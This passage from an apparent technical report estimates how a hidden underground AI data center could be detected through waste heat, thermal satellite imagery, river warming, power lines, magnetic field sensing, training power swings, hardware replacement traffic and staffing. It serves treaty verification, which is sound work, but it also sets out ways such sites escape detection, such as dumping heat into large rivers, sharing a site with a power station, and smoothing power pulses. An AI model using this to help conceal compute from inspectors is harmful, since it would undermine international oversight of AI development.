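Q = P ÷ (ρ c ΔT)

where ρ is the density of the water or air, c is its specific heat and ΔT is how much it warms. For evaporation, the mass of water needed per second is P divided by 2.45 megajoules per kilogram, the energy that evaporates water at ordinary temperatures.

| Way out | 100 MW example | 1 GW example | Needs at the surface |
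|---|---|---|---|
| Water warmed by 10°C | 2.4 m³ per second | 24 m³ per second | Intake, pumps and outfall on a river, lake or coast |
| Evaporation | 3,500 m³ of water per day | 35,000 m³ of water per day | Cooling towers and a water supply |
| Air warmed by 15°C | 5,500 m³ per second | 55,000 m³ per second | Large openings, or rows of radiators and fans |

Water cooling needs the smallest openings. At 2 meters per second, the smaller site's flow would fit in a pipe 1.2 meters across and the larger site's in one about 4 meters across. But the site must draw water from a source such as a fjord, as Lefdal does, and return it. The intake needs screens to keep out debris and fish, and the pumps need electricity. Pipes can run for kilometers, so the outfall may be far from the tunnel entrance.

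Evaporation needs far less water, because each kilogram that evaporates carries off about 60 times as much heat as a kilogram warmed by 10 degrees. The Army's figure for a hardened cooling tower converts to about 3,700 cubic meters a day for 100 MW, close to the value in the table. Operators also have to drain and replace some of the water before salts build up, so the site would actually need more. Tanker trucks holding 30 cubic meters would have to make about 120 deliveries a day, so a site would almost certainly use a pipeline, wells or a nearby river.

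Air is available everywhere, but removing the heat takes very large volumes of it. With air moving at 10 meters per second, the smaller site would need 550 square meters of exhaust openings and about the same area for intake. The exhaust alone would fill more than eleven tunnels the size of the portals at Pickaxe Mountain. The larger site would need ten times the area. The intakes in the 1986 manual, which supply people with filtered air, measure only 0.1 to 0.5 square meters.

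Fans would also use a lot of power. The U.S. Army warns that fans account for the largest share of an air cooling system's power use once duct resistance exceeds about 5 inches of water, or 1,250 pascals. At that pressure, moving the smaller site's air would take about 7 MW even with perfectly efficient fans. Tencent's tunnels in Guizhou show that cooling with outside air can work at a smaller scale. At their estimated 22 MW, the tunnels would need about 1,200 cubic meters of air per second, and they have five entrances about 15 meters high.

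A builder can avoid large air tunnels by piping warm water to radiators on the surface. If air passes through the radiators at 2.5 meters per second, the smaller site needs about 2,200 square meters of them and the larger site about 22,000. According to the U.S. Army, evaporative towers need about half as much air as direct air cooling. They would still be conspicuous. Analysts already use cooling equipment to identify surface data centers and estimate how much power they use.

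Whichever route the heat takes, the flow multiplied by the temperature rise stays the same, so an operator who spreads the heat through twice as much water or air halves the temperature rise but needs bigger pipes, pumps, fans or openings. Thermal sensors therefore work best on outlets where the heat is concentrated. Ordinary photographs work best where it is very diluted, because the equipment and openings are larger.

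### What thermal satellites can resolve

Everything at ordinary temperatures gives off infrared radiation, and warmer surfaces give off more. Landsat, the American public satellite program, measures this radiation in pixels 100 meters across and provides the images for free. A satellite mostly detects the warm surfaces around an outlet, since the air is largely transparent at these wavelengths.

If the smaller site's exhaust openings made 550 square meters of surface 15 degrees warmer than its surroundings, the average temperature across a 10,000-square-meter Landsat pixel would rise by only about 0.8 degrees. With 2,200 square meters of equally warm radiators, the rise would be about 3.3 degrees. Sunlit and shaded slopes, or bare rock and forest, can easily differ by that much. The larger site's radiators could fill two whole pixels and would be much easier to detect, especially at night.

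SatVu, a British company, sells thermal images with pixels 3.5 meters across. At that size, the smaller site's openings would cover about 45 pixels and its radiators about 180. But a satellite looking down cannot see far into a horizontal tunnel, so the warm walls inside might not appear.

SatVu claims in its marketing article *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that its images show when individual chillers and substations start working, often days or weeks before a public announcement. At a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, for example, it says analysts can tell which units in the electrical yard are under load. The article gives no error rates or comparisons with operators' records, and all its examples are surface sites.

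Thick cloud blocks infrared, although SatVu also says that its oversight works "regardless of weather". Its images would be hard to rely on in Guizhou, a province known for overcast skies. Each scene covers 16 square kilometers, so covering the province once would take about 11,000 scenes. The images are better suited to checking a list of suspicious mines and tunnels than to searching a whole country.

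SatVu's HotSat-2 satellite is also limited in how well it can measure water temperature. According to Teague and colleagues, it records mid-wave infrared, at wavelengths of about 3.7 to 5 micrometers. Sensors usually find the true temperature of water by comparing two channels outside that range, near 11 and 12 micrometers, because the difference between them shows how much radiation moisture in the air has absorbed. HotSat-2 could still show that one patch of water is warmer than the patch beside it, which may be enough to reveal an outfall.

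### Warm water in rivers and lakes

Teague and colleagues developed a simple mixing formula for data centers on the seabed, and it works for rivers and lakes too:

ΔT = P ÷ (ρ c v w d)

The speed v, width w and depth d describe the moving water that mixes with the heat. For a river, their product is simply its flow. Take a river 100 meters wide and 3 meters deep that moves at 1 meter per second, a flow of 300 cubic meters per second. For the 100 MW example, the rise after complete mixing would be

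100,000,000 ÷ (4,180,000 × 300) ≈ 0.08°C

The 1 GW example would warm the same river by 0.8°C.

Teague and colleagues use 0.3 to 0.5°C as the natural variation in calmer parts of the ocean. By that standard, the larger site's heat would be detectable in the river, but the smaller site's would not. The smaller site would warm the river by 0.3°C only if the flow fell below about 80 cubic meters per second, and the larger site only if it fell below about 800. Detection would be harder than these limits suggest, because sunshine, tributaries and dams can change a river's temperature by more than half a degree in a day. Comparing the water just above and just below a suspected outfall would remove much of that variation. Images from the dry season would also help, because the river then has less water to dilute the heat.

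The water is much warmer close to the outfall, before it has mixed. By the time the smaller site's discharge has cooled to 2 degrees above the river, it has mixed into about 12 cubic meters per second of flow. In the example river, that flow would occupy a strip 4 meters wide along the bank, about the width of one SatVu pixel and a tiny fraction of a Landsat pixel. The larger site's strip would be 40 meters wide, less than half a Landsat pixel. Warm water tends to float, so the real strips might be wider and shallower.

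Heat disperses less easily in still water. Teague and colleagues calculate that releasing 150 MW into a calm lake 35 meters deep, with a slow wind-driven current, would raise the water temperature by about 0.7°C. The rise grows to about 2.4°C in summer, when a warm upper layer forms and the heat mixes through only the top 10 meters. The same calculation for the 100 MW example gives about 0.5°C and 1.6°C, so the warming would be at the edge of natural variation for part of the year and above it in summer.

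Satellites have detected warm-water plumes. Teague and colleagues cite work by Yu-Hwan Ahn and colleagues (2006), who traced warm water from South Korea's Younggwang nuclear plant up to 100 km along the coast. That plant generates about 5,900 MW of electricity, and nuclear plants typically discharge about twice as much heat as they produce in electricity, so its plume carried perhaps 120 times as much heat as the 100 MW example would release. The plume also entered the sea at the surface. A discharge at depth would mix with colder water as it rose, leaving a weaker temperature signal at the surface.

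### Vapor, open water and shimmering air

Some signs of heat are visible without a thermal camera. A cooling tower releases warm, humid air, and its moisture can condense into fog when it mixes with colder air. For example, saturated air at 25°C holds about 23 grams of water vapor per cubic meter. Mixing it with an equal volume of air at 0°C and 50% relative humidity produces air at about 12.5°C with about 12.7 grams of water per cubic meter. Air at that temperature can hold only about 11 grams as vapor, so the rest condenses into a plume.

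The 100 MW example would evaporate about 41 kilograms of water per second, enough to make a large white cloud on a cold, damp morning. A satellite could photograph the cloud and its shadow. On a hot, dry afternoon the same tower might produce no visible plume, so a summer image without a plume doesn't rule out a cooling tower. Pure air cooling produces no plume because it adds no moisture.

Warm water can also keep a patch of a frozen lake or river open. If open water loses 250 watts per square meter to the air on a cold day, 100 MW of heat could keep about 40 hectares free of ice, and 1 GW about 4 square kilometers. The smaller patch would cover 4,000 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image, so an analyst could spot it without measuring its temperature. Wind and colder air would shrink it, and fast currents or releases from a dam can also keep water open. An opening that appears for the first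 time in a winter of ordinary weather would be stronger evidence of waste heat than one that returns every year.

On the ground, an observer could look for heat shimmer, the wavering of distant objects seen through hot air. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, considered it as a way to find the exhaust vents of underground sites. Happer, Cornwall and colleagues (1999), in *Characterization of Underground Facilities*, estimate the angle by which a warm plume bends light as

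θ ≈ (n − 1) × (ΔT/T) × (ΔZ/ΔX)

Here n is the refractive index of air, which measures how much it slows light. The plume is ΔT degrees warmer than air at absolute temperature T. ΔZ is the plume's thickness along the line of sight, and ΔX is the distance over which the temperature changes at its edge.

What matters for detection is how far the background appears to move compared with the smallest detail the observer's lens can resolve. That ratio is

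r = θ D L₂ ÷ (λ (L₁ + L₂))

where D is the width of the lens, λ is the wavelength of light, L₁ is the distance to the plume and L₂ is the distance from the plume to the background. Happer and colleagues imagine an observer with a 6-centimeter lens, 3 km from a plume that is 3 meters thick and 30 degrees warmer than the air. The hill behind it is 10 km from the observer.

They give the result as 110, but their own numbers give 70. They also use 0.001 for n − 1, but the value for air is about 0.0003. With that correction the ratio is about 20, and for exhaust only 15 degrees warmer it is about 10. The errors therefore don't change the conclusion that the shimmer could easily be seen through a small telescope from several kilometers away.

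A satellite could not see the shimmer above a vent, because the ground lies only a few meters behind the plume. Over that distance, the plume bends light so slightly that the ground would appear to move by about a millimeter, far too little to see from orbit. Happer and colleagues conclude that the observer almost has to be near the ground, with a distant background in view. Shimmer could help someone already near a suspected site locate its vents, but it is little use for searching a country.

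### Unexplained heat

A concealed data center's heat is hard to get rid of, and Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging particularly promising for finding such sites. How clearly the heat shows depends on where it goes, because a satellite measures the temperature of surfaces. The same 100 MW can make a row of radiators obviously hot or warm a big river by less than a tenth of a degree. Wasil and colleagues list pumping heat into a large body of water as a way to defeat remote sensing. The precedents they give are nuclear inspectors' use of satellite images and a study of a Chinese nuclear test site, neither of which involves finding a data center by its heat.

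Infrared would work best on the 1 GW example, which has its cooling equipment on the surface. It could probably confirm that a suspected 100 MW site had started running, if analysts already knew where to look and the heat came out in a compact area. An image taken soon after startup could still give a treaty partner some warning before a training run finished. For the 100 MW example that discharges its cooling water into a large river, a thermal image showing no unusual heat would be very weak evidence that the site wasn't running.

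Even a clear detection would not identify the source of the heat. Power stations, steelworks, refineries and paper mills also discharge warm water, often in much larger amounts. A nuclear station that generates only 50 MW of electricity would release about as much heat as the 100 MW example. Wasil and colleagues suggest using machine learning to sort satellite images, but a program trained on surface data centers would learn to recognize buildings and rooftop chillers, which may be missing at a tunnel site.

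Analysts could narrow the search by matching each warm outlet to a known source. A coal plant has a chimney and fuel deliveries, and a steelworks ships out steel. An active mine blows out warm air, but many large mines move only hundreds of cubic meters per second, well below the 5,500 that air cooling would require for the smaller site. A closed mine that began to release heat around the clock, with no product leaving it, would deserve a closer look. Steady heat alone would be weak evidence, because many factories also run day and night.

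Matching outlets to known sources would work less well if a cluster shared a site with a large power station. Wasil and colleagues mention disguising a data center as a power plant or placing it inside one. A nuclear station that generates 1 GW of electricity releases about 2 GW of heat, so a 100 MW cluster would add about 5 percent, which ordinary changes in the station's output could hide. An observer would have to compare how much heat the station releases with how much electricity it sends to the grid.

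## Power lines, substations and on-site generation

A cluster draws as much power as it gives off in heat. A 100 MW site needs far more than an ordinary local supply can provide, so it must have either its own connection to the high-voltage grid or its own power station. An outsider can estimate how much power an underground site could use from its lines, transformers and fuel deliveries, and may be able to tell what kind of machinery uses it by measuring the current.

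### From the transmission line to the rack

Grid operators move large amounts of power at high voltage because the heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current, and a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. Most lines carry alternating current in sets of three conductors. Engineers call each set a circuit, and the power it delivers is

P = √3 V I cos φ

Here V is the voltage between two of the conductors and I is the current in each. The power factor, cos φ, measures how closely the current is in phase with the voltage, and 0.95 is a reasonable value for a data center.

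At 132 kilovolts (kV), the voltage of Lefdal's connection, the 100 MW example would draw about 460 amperes. A common aluminum conductor about 3 centimeters thick can carry roughly 900 amperes, so one circuit would be enough for it. The 1 GW example would draw 4,600 amperes at that voltage and need six circuits. At 400 kV it would draw 1,520 amperes, which one circuit can carry if each conductor is a bundle of two wires.

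One fault would shut down a site fed by a single circuit, so large customers usually want a second circuit that can carry the full load. The table gives typical dimensions for overhead lines and open-air substations, though these vary between countries.

| | 100 MW example | 1 GW example |
|---|---|---|
| Line voltage | 110–220 kV | 400–500 kV |
| Circuits, including a spare | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| Width of cleared corridor | 25–40 m | 50–75 m |
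| Distance between towers | 200–350 m | 300–500 m |
| Main transformers | 2 of about 120 MVA | 4 of about 400 MVA |
| Substation area | 1–2 hectares | 5–15 hectares |

Transformer ratings are in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which equal megawatts when the power factor is 1.

The transformers lower the voltage, often to 10–35 kV, and cables carry the power into the tunnels. At 33 kV, the smaller site would need about four cable circuits of 500 amperes each and the larger site almost 40. A few high-voltage cables could instead feed transformers inside the mountain. Hydropower stations such as Baihetan already have transformer caverns, so a site with no surface substation could still have a large load.

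The rest of the route is indoors. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW data center that Meta filled with about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. Its power passes through 60 main switchboards, each rated at about 3 MW, then through smaller switchboards to panels rated at 197.5 kW, which feed the racks. The 100 MW example would need about 33 of the 3 MW switchboards.

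Further converters in the racks reduce the voltage to less than 1 volt at the chip. A 1,000-watt chip therefore draws more than 1,000 amperes, over twice the current in the 132 kV line that supplies the smaller site.

### Following a line to its end

Wires are usually too thin to see on satellite images, but the towers and their shadows show up well at half-meter resolution. In a forest, the strip cleared for the line is even easier to see. A corridor 30 meters wide is three pixels across on free Sentinel-2 images, and 20 kilometers of it covers 60 hectares, ten times the area of the smaller site's spoil dump. In desert or farmland there may be no cleared strip, so the analyst has to trace the line from tower to tower.

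The last tower on an overhead power line is usually sturdier than the others because the wires pull on it from only one side. The wires normally run from it to a substation. If they instead go down the tower into the ground, the line continues as a buried cable, and the customer may be some distance away.

Taller towers and longer insulators indicate a higher voltage, and the arms of the towers show how many circuits they can hold. The voltage and number of circuits together give a ceiling on the power delivered, but the actual load may be much lower if the owner built for future growth or several customers share the line.

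Counting transformers gives a second estimate, but it depends on how many are kept in reserve. The Bank of Communications' 94 MVA of transformers in Gui'an, for example, would supply about 89 MW if the bank used all of them, but only about 45 MW if it kept half in reserve. Thermal images might narrow the range by showing which transformers are warm.

Power is also an imprecise guide to computing capacity. Ardestani and colleagues calculate that their 150 MW could run 108,000 H100s, or 86,000 GB200s with 1.9 times the total performance. The GB200 figure assumes that Meta limits each chip to 960 watts instead of its maximum of 1,200. Each chip then runs slightly slower, but the site can power more of them, so its total output rises by about 11 percent.

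A power line is most useful for ruling out sites that would need more power than it can carry. One ordinary 132 kV circuit into a mountain could supply the 100 MW example from the grid, but not the 1 GW example. If a line can carry far more than the visible customer seems to need, the analyst has a reason to look more closely.

Maps of the grid make this search faster. Volunteers have traced many of the world's high-voltage lines in OpenStreetMap, a free online map, and researchers have trained software to recognize towers in satellite images. Another approach is to infer probable line routes from roads and lights visible at night. This would tend to miss a line that ends at a dark hillside, so a tower outside the predicted routes could be a useful lead.

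### Grid records and transformer orders

A grid connection can leave a paper trail long before the chips arrive. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong et al., 2026) reports that building a data center typically takes 18 to 36 months, while the grid work takes 5 to 10 years. The wait varies by city, from about 2 years in Mumbai to 10 in Tokyo and Amsterdam. Applications, network studies and environmental reports accumulate during that time. Examples include the published assessments of the 220 kV substations for Huawei's campus in Guizhou.

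These delays are for ordinary commercial projects. A government could move its own project to the front of the queue and classify the records. Since January 2026, the Netherlands has openly given priority to certain socially important connections, including those for national defense.

National electricity statistics are too coarse to fill the gap. China uses about 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, and the 100 MW load in the example would add less than 0.01 percent to that, far less than the grid loses in its wires. The same load would stand out in the records of a single substation, but an outsider would need the grid company's help or a leak to see those records.

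Large transformers are another possible lead because manufacturers build them to order and they need special transport. Song and colleagues, citing the International Energy Agency, say that average delivery times for large transformers and power cables roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. An order for four 400 MVA units without a plausible customer would deserve attention. But the smaller site's transformers are common equipment, and a country that makes its own transformers would leave no import record.

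### Buried cables and on-site power

Burying the power line removes the towers, but crews still have to dig a trench, and they usually join sections of cable every several hundred meters. Vegetation may cover the disturbed ground within a few years, so images taken during construction are the most useful.

A long alternating-current cable also charges and discharges in every cycle. At 400 kV this draws roughly 15 amperes per kilometer, so long routes need compensating equipment at intervals, usually on the surface. Direct current avoids the problem but needs large converter stations at both ends.

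A site that generates its own electricity may have no power line. The table gives the approximate needs of four power sources, assuming that the gas turbines and diesel engines are 40 percent efficient and that the water for hydropower falls 100 meters.

| Source | 100 MW example | 1 GW example | What an observer could look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | 600,000 m³ of gas per day | 6 million m³ per day | Pipeline, air intakes, hot exhaust |
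| Diesel engines | 20 tanker trucks per day | 200 per day | Fuel tanks, steady truck traffic, exhaust |
| Hydropower | 110 m³ of water per second | 1,100 m³ per second | Dam or intake, reservoir, outflow |
| Nuclear reactor | 300 MW of reactor heat | 3,000 MW | Extra cooling, specialist suppliers, security |

Gas turbines at data centers are no longer unusual. *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* (2026), by the data company Cleanview, counts about 2 GW of working power plants that supply data centers directly instead of through the grid. In New Albany, Ohio, two 200 MW off-grid plants for Meta were nearly complete about a year after construction began. Cleanview found projects like these by reviewing hundreds of documents and satellite images, so avoiding the grid did not hide them.

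At 40 percent efficiency, gas turbines that supply 100 MW of electricity also release 150 MW of heat, mostly in exhaust at around 500°C. This exhaust must be vented to the open air, and it is much hotter than anything leaving the computer halls. The Renaissance System's planned underground data center would have even more exhaust to vent if it ran on gas.

Hydropower sites are harder to interpret because a dam needs tunnels, roads and transformers anyway. A cluster next to the turbine hall could take its power through short internal cables. An observer could estimate the station's output from the water flow and the height of the drop, then compare it with the power leaving on the lines. The comparison would work best at a small station. At Baihetan, the 1 GW example would use the output of only one of 16 turbines, and uncertainty about the flow could easily hide a difference that small.

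A nuclear reactor needs no regular fuel deliveries. According to Scher and Thiergart, at least 100 American naval reactors exist, and they produce from tens of megawatts to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity each. One of the more powerful ones could supply the 100 MW example, but the 1 GW example would need several. Scher and Thiergart conclude that a state could probably set up hundreds of megawatts covertly, though not easily.

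That argument concerns only power supply. A reactor would make the cooling problem worse, because the 100 MW site in the example would then have to release about 300 MW of heat in total. It would also draw the attention of nuclear analysts, who have their own ways of looking for reactors.

### Measuring the current in a line

The current in a power line creates a magnetic field that alternates at the grid's frequency of 50 or 60 hertz. In JASON's 1999 study, Happer and colleagues describe airborne sensors that use these fields to map power lines. The sensors could reportedly detect lines up to 40 kilometers away and up to 100 meters underground. From an altitude of 100 meters, they could locate a line to within about 5 meters.

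The three currents in a circuit nearly cancel each other's fields, and the small imbalance between them is what makes detection at long range possible. If the conductors are a distance s apart and each carries a current I, of which I₀ is unbalanced, the two parts of the field at a distance r are roughly

B(balanced) ≈ μ₀ I s ÷ (2πr²)

B(unbalanced) ≈ μ₀ I₀ ÷ (2πr)

where μ₀ is the magnetic constant. Suppose the smaller site's 460 amperes flow through a buried cable with conductors 20 centimeters apart and an imbalance of 1 ampere. At 100 meters, each part of the field is about 2 nanoteslas, tens of thousands of times the sensor noise that Happer and colleagues give for one second of measurement. At 40 kilometers, the balanced part has sunk below the noise but the unbalanced part is still about 100 times stronger than it.

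Overlapping fields from other power lines in the area would make the long-range figure less useful, especially in industrial districts. Happer and colleagues suggest using the sensors to find the substation that feeds an underground site, then placing small devices on or near its lines. In their summary, they rate power-line monitoring as promising, at a range of about 100 meters.

The small devices could run on energy from the line's field and report by radio. Current over time would show when the site is busy. Distortions in the shape of the voltage and current would show what sort of equipment is running, since a motor draws current differently from a rectifier, which turns alternating current into direct current. Computers and aluminum smelters both run on direct current, so the distortion alone wouldn't identify an AI cluster.

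Happer and colleagues also considered measurements from 100 kilometers away or more. A radar might pick up the tiny vibrations that current causes in cables and towers, or a receiver might detect radio noise from electrical discharges around the wires. They say both ideas would need considerable work.

### Power swings during training

AI training can make power draw rise and fall in a pattern that few other loads share. In each training step, the GPUs calculate at nearly full power and then exchange results. During the exchange, their power can fall almost to the idle level. Because thousands of GPUs do this together, the changes add up. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. In its measurements of a large training job, most of the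 variation was at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second. The pattern also changes when the job pauses to save a copy of the model.

Choukse and colleagues attribute more than half of a server's power to its GPUs. The unsmoothed swing could therefore be about 40 MW in the 100 MW example, which delivers 83 MW to its computers, and about 400 MW in the 1 GW example.

Such swings can spread beyond the site. NVIDIA warns that sudden changes in a training load can cause voltage spikes or sags for other customers on the grid. In January 2019, a faulty power station in Florida caused regular swings of about 200 MW until operators took it out of service. Instruments recorded the swings across the eastern North American grid.

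An observer with a voltage recorder elsewhere on the grid might therefore detect a large training run, perhaps without entering the host country. This would be harder on a larger grid. A 40 MW swing is about 0.6 percent of peak demand on the island of Ireland but only about 0.003 percent of China's. A recorder near the site's own substation would have a much better chance of detecting it.

Grid operators don't want these swings either. They can shake the shafts of turbines at their natural frequencies or set off oscillations in long transmission lines, so data centers have strong reasons to smooth them. Choukse and colleagues tested three methods:

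- Software gives the GPUs extra calculations whenever their power drops. Their version slowed training by less than 5 percent.
- A setting on the GPU keeps its power above a chosen floor. In a simulation with the floor at 90 percent of rated power, the job used 10.5 percent more energy.
- Batteries or capacitors in the racks charge when the GPUs draw little power and discharge when they draw a lot. This wastes much less energy but costs more to install.

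The GPU setting can't remove the pattern by itself. Choukse and colleagues calculate that it would still leave variations of at least 20 percent of rated power, too much for a 100 MW job on a grid that allows only 10 MW. They recommend combining the setting with energy storage in the racks.

Software has since done better in practice. At Meta's 150 MW data center, Ardestani and colleagues ran a program that continuously adds dummy calculations and cuts them back when the chip is needed for real work. They report that it completely removed the training pulses across the cluster and reduced performance by less than 3 percent.

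*Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) reports that repeated charging and discharging can wear out larger batteries, and proposes delaying the start of some jobs by a few seconds so that their peaks don't coincide. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) describes batteries as promising but their control as an open challenge. Despite these problems, a well-funded operator could still use the methods that already work.

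Regular power swings that continued for weeks would therefore be strong evidence of synchronized training. Ordinary operators also smooth their loads, so a flat load would be little evidence for or against such training, and it wouldn't suggest that anyone is hiding something.

Power changes from a job starting or stopping are harder to smooth than its regular pulses. Evening out a 40 MW swing that repeats every second takes only about 3 kilowatt-hours of storage. But Alberta's grid operator limits changes in large loads to 10 MW per minute, according to Song and colleagues. If the smaller site lost its whole load at once, it would need about 8,000 kilowatt-hours of spare storage capacity to stay within that limit. Choukse and colleagues say that storage for such rare events may not be worth its cost, so an observer might see a job start or crash even when its regular pulses are invisible.

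### Other large, steady loads

Power use is an imperfect way to find AI sites because many other customers also use large amounts around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten name smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants, among others. They also cite a U.S. Energy Information Administration count of 137 cryptocurrency-mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. These sites average 75 MW each, so the 100 MW example would look like a somewhat larger than average crypto mine. The biggest of them draws up to 500 MW, half as much as the 1 GW example.

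Power alone therefore identifies neither a data center nor an AI cluster, but as with unexplained heat, an analyst can check many of the innocent explanations. An aluminum smelter uses about 14 megawatt-hours per tonne of metal, so one drawing 100 MW would produce about 170 tonnes a day and bring in roughly twice that weight of alumina, its raw material. A metal mine using 100 MW mostly to crush and grind ore, at 20 kilowatt-hours per tonne, would process 120,000 tonnes a day. An observer who saw the power line but no matching freight would have good reason to doubt either explanation.

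Crypto mining resembles AI computing more closely because it also turns electricity into heat and ships nothing. But mining machines work independently, so a crypto site's power draw should not pulse like that of an unsmoothed training cluster. If the cluster's operator smooths the load, outside measurements may not distinguish the two. Crypto miners rarely put their machines inside mountains, however, so a site there would still need explaining even if its power use was consistent with crypto mining.

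Koopmanschap and Barten's version of power monitoring relies on electricity companies sharing their customers' records. That could work under a treaty with broad access, but a state hiding a cluster would probably control the company. Outsiders would then have only images and their own measurements, which are much better for checking a suspected site than for searching a whole grid.

The 5,000-chip sites that worry Scher and Thiergart would be even harder to pick out. Each would draw 6 or 7 MW, which an ordinary local line can carry, and thousands of factories, hospitals and offices each use as much.

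## Running a secret site for years

A finished site needs people and goods for as long as it runs. Technicians replace broken parts, guards change shifts, and trucks bring chemicals, fuel and new hardware. This traffic is much lighter than during digging, but each new employee or supplier adds someone who knows something about the site.

### How often the hardware fails

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, during 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 language model on 16,384 H100s. That is about one unexpected interruption every three hours. Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. In ordinary training, each accelerator needs results from the others to continue, so one failed part can stop the whole job.

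If failures rose in proportion to size, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have

419 × (100,000 ÷ 16,384) ÷ 54 ≈ 47 interruptions per day

or one every 30 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of about the same size. Even reliable equipment fails this often in such numbers. *MCCL* (2026) cites a calculation that if each link between a server and a network switch lasted five years on average, a 100,000-GPU cluster would still have its first failure within half an hour.

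Newer data from Meta show that extrapolating from a smaller job can underestimate how often a larger one is interrupted. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, that rate would mean one interruption every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, but the paper gives an interval of 18 minutes at that size. A cluster that large spans several buildings and needs more network equipment, which may account for part of the difference.

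Failure rates also change over time. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose operators cut the daily failure rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent by fixing recurring faults. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a sevenfold variation in the failure rate within one cluster of 16,000 older GPUs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month.

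The table applies these rates to the 100 MW example, assuming 70,000 H100s in 8,750 servers. The last two rows also assume that the published percentages refer to servers.

| Source | Published rate | 100 MW example, per day |
|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs | 33 interruptions, about 26 from hardware |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | 20 interruptions, about 16 from hardware |
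| IBM, cited in *ReviveMoE* | 2–5% per month | 6–15 hardware failures |
| *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* | 0.1% per day, after fixes | 9 failures |

### Spare parts and new chips

Most interruptions don't lead to a delivery. Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* notes that only three of the Llama 3 incidents required significant manual work, because software handled the rest. One bad server can also cause many interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions, all involving numerical errors, to seven servers.

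The Llama 3 figures still give a rough upper limit on replacements. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*, faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions and their memory another 72. If each had required a new GPU, Meta would have replaced about 9 percent of its GPUs per year. At that rate, the 100 MW example would need about 6,400 H100s a year, or 17 a day. A day's replacements would fit in a small van, so an analyst would have little chance of noticing them in satellite images and a better chance by following chip sales.

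A larger stock of spares would reduce the number of deliveries. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes hardware problems almost every week during a training run on 60 servers, with four more in reserve. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois over 855 days and projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to cover failures. For the smaller site, that would be 3,500 to 14,000 extra H100s, which would make the original purchase more conspicuous.

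Repairs need skilled people as well as parts. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that repair times in a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators depended mainly on when outside technicians could service the hardware. IBM also found that many failures needed the vendor's help to fix. The operators of a secret site would have to admit such technicians or train their own.

The operator could instead leave broken machines where they are. Microsoft did this with Natick, an experimental data center sealed and left on the seabed for two years. Teague and colleagues report that less than 1 percent of its 864 servers failed, about one eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft credited the nitrogen inside the capsule and the absence of people who might knock cables loose. But Natick had no GPUs, so it is a poor guide to how an unattended AI cluster would fare.

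Failures also prolong the training run, so the site must stay hidden for longer. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on 100,000 GPUs could take 10 of the 18 minutes between failures, leaving 44 percent of the time for training. Their method lets most of the cluster keep working while one part restarts, which raises the share of time spent training to 80 percent. Without it, the same run would take 1.8 times as long.

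A site that operates for years also needs new chips to keep up. Teague and colleagues say a new GPU generation appears every 12 to 18 months. Replacing all 640 racks in the 100 MW example would mean moving about 870 tonnes of equipment, or 64 truckloads of ten racks each. An analyst could easily miss those trucks, but few companies could supply 46,000 new accelerators.

### Water, fuel and data

Cooling towers need chemicals to control scale, corrosion and bacteria, and operators have to replace the chemicals that leave with the drained water. If the smaller site let the salts become five times as concentrated, it would drain about 875 cubic meters of water a day. At 100 grams of chemicals per cubic meter drained, it would use 32 tonnes a year, less than two truckloads. The drained water could be easier to find than the trucks, because it is salty and contains traces of the chemicals.

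Backup generators need regular tests, and stored diesel needs sampling and filtering. If generators for the full 100 MW ran for half an hour each month at 30 percent load, they would burn about 45,000 liters a year, or about one and a half tanker loads. The tests would be a better signature than the fuel deliveries, because hot exhaust would appear at the same outlets on a regular schedule.

Data traffic may reveal little about a site that trains a text model on its own, because the site would not need a permanent high-capacity connection. Fifteen trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models learn from) take up about 60 terabytes at 4 bytes each, which fits on a few large drives. A finished model with 2 trillion parameters takes up about 4 terabytes at 2 bytes each. Video data would be much larger, and a site that answered users' questions or trained a model jointly with other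 sites would need a permanent high-capacity connection.

### How many people work there

Lefdal has about 47 employees and 40 MW online. At that ratio, the 100 MW example would employ about 120 people and the 1 GW example about 1,200. The ratio probably overstates the larger site's needs, because one control room can run many halls. But it may leave out technicians who work for Lefdal's customers. Some sites may need fewer people, since Vertiv says Tencent's tunnels run without day-to-day staff.

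A secret site would need more guards than a commercial one. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for days off and holidays, so ten posts would take 50. If hardware failed 26 times a day and each repair took three hours, repairs would keep about ten technicians busy each day. With cooks, drivers and managers, the smaller site might employ 150 to 300 people and the larger 500 to 1,500. Parked cars, buses or new housing could show roughly how many people work there.

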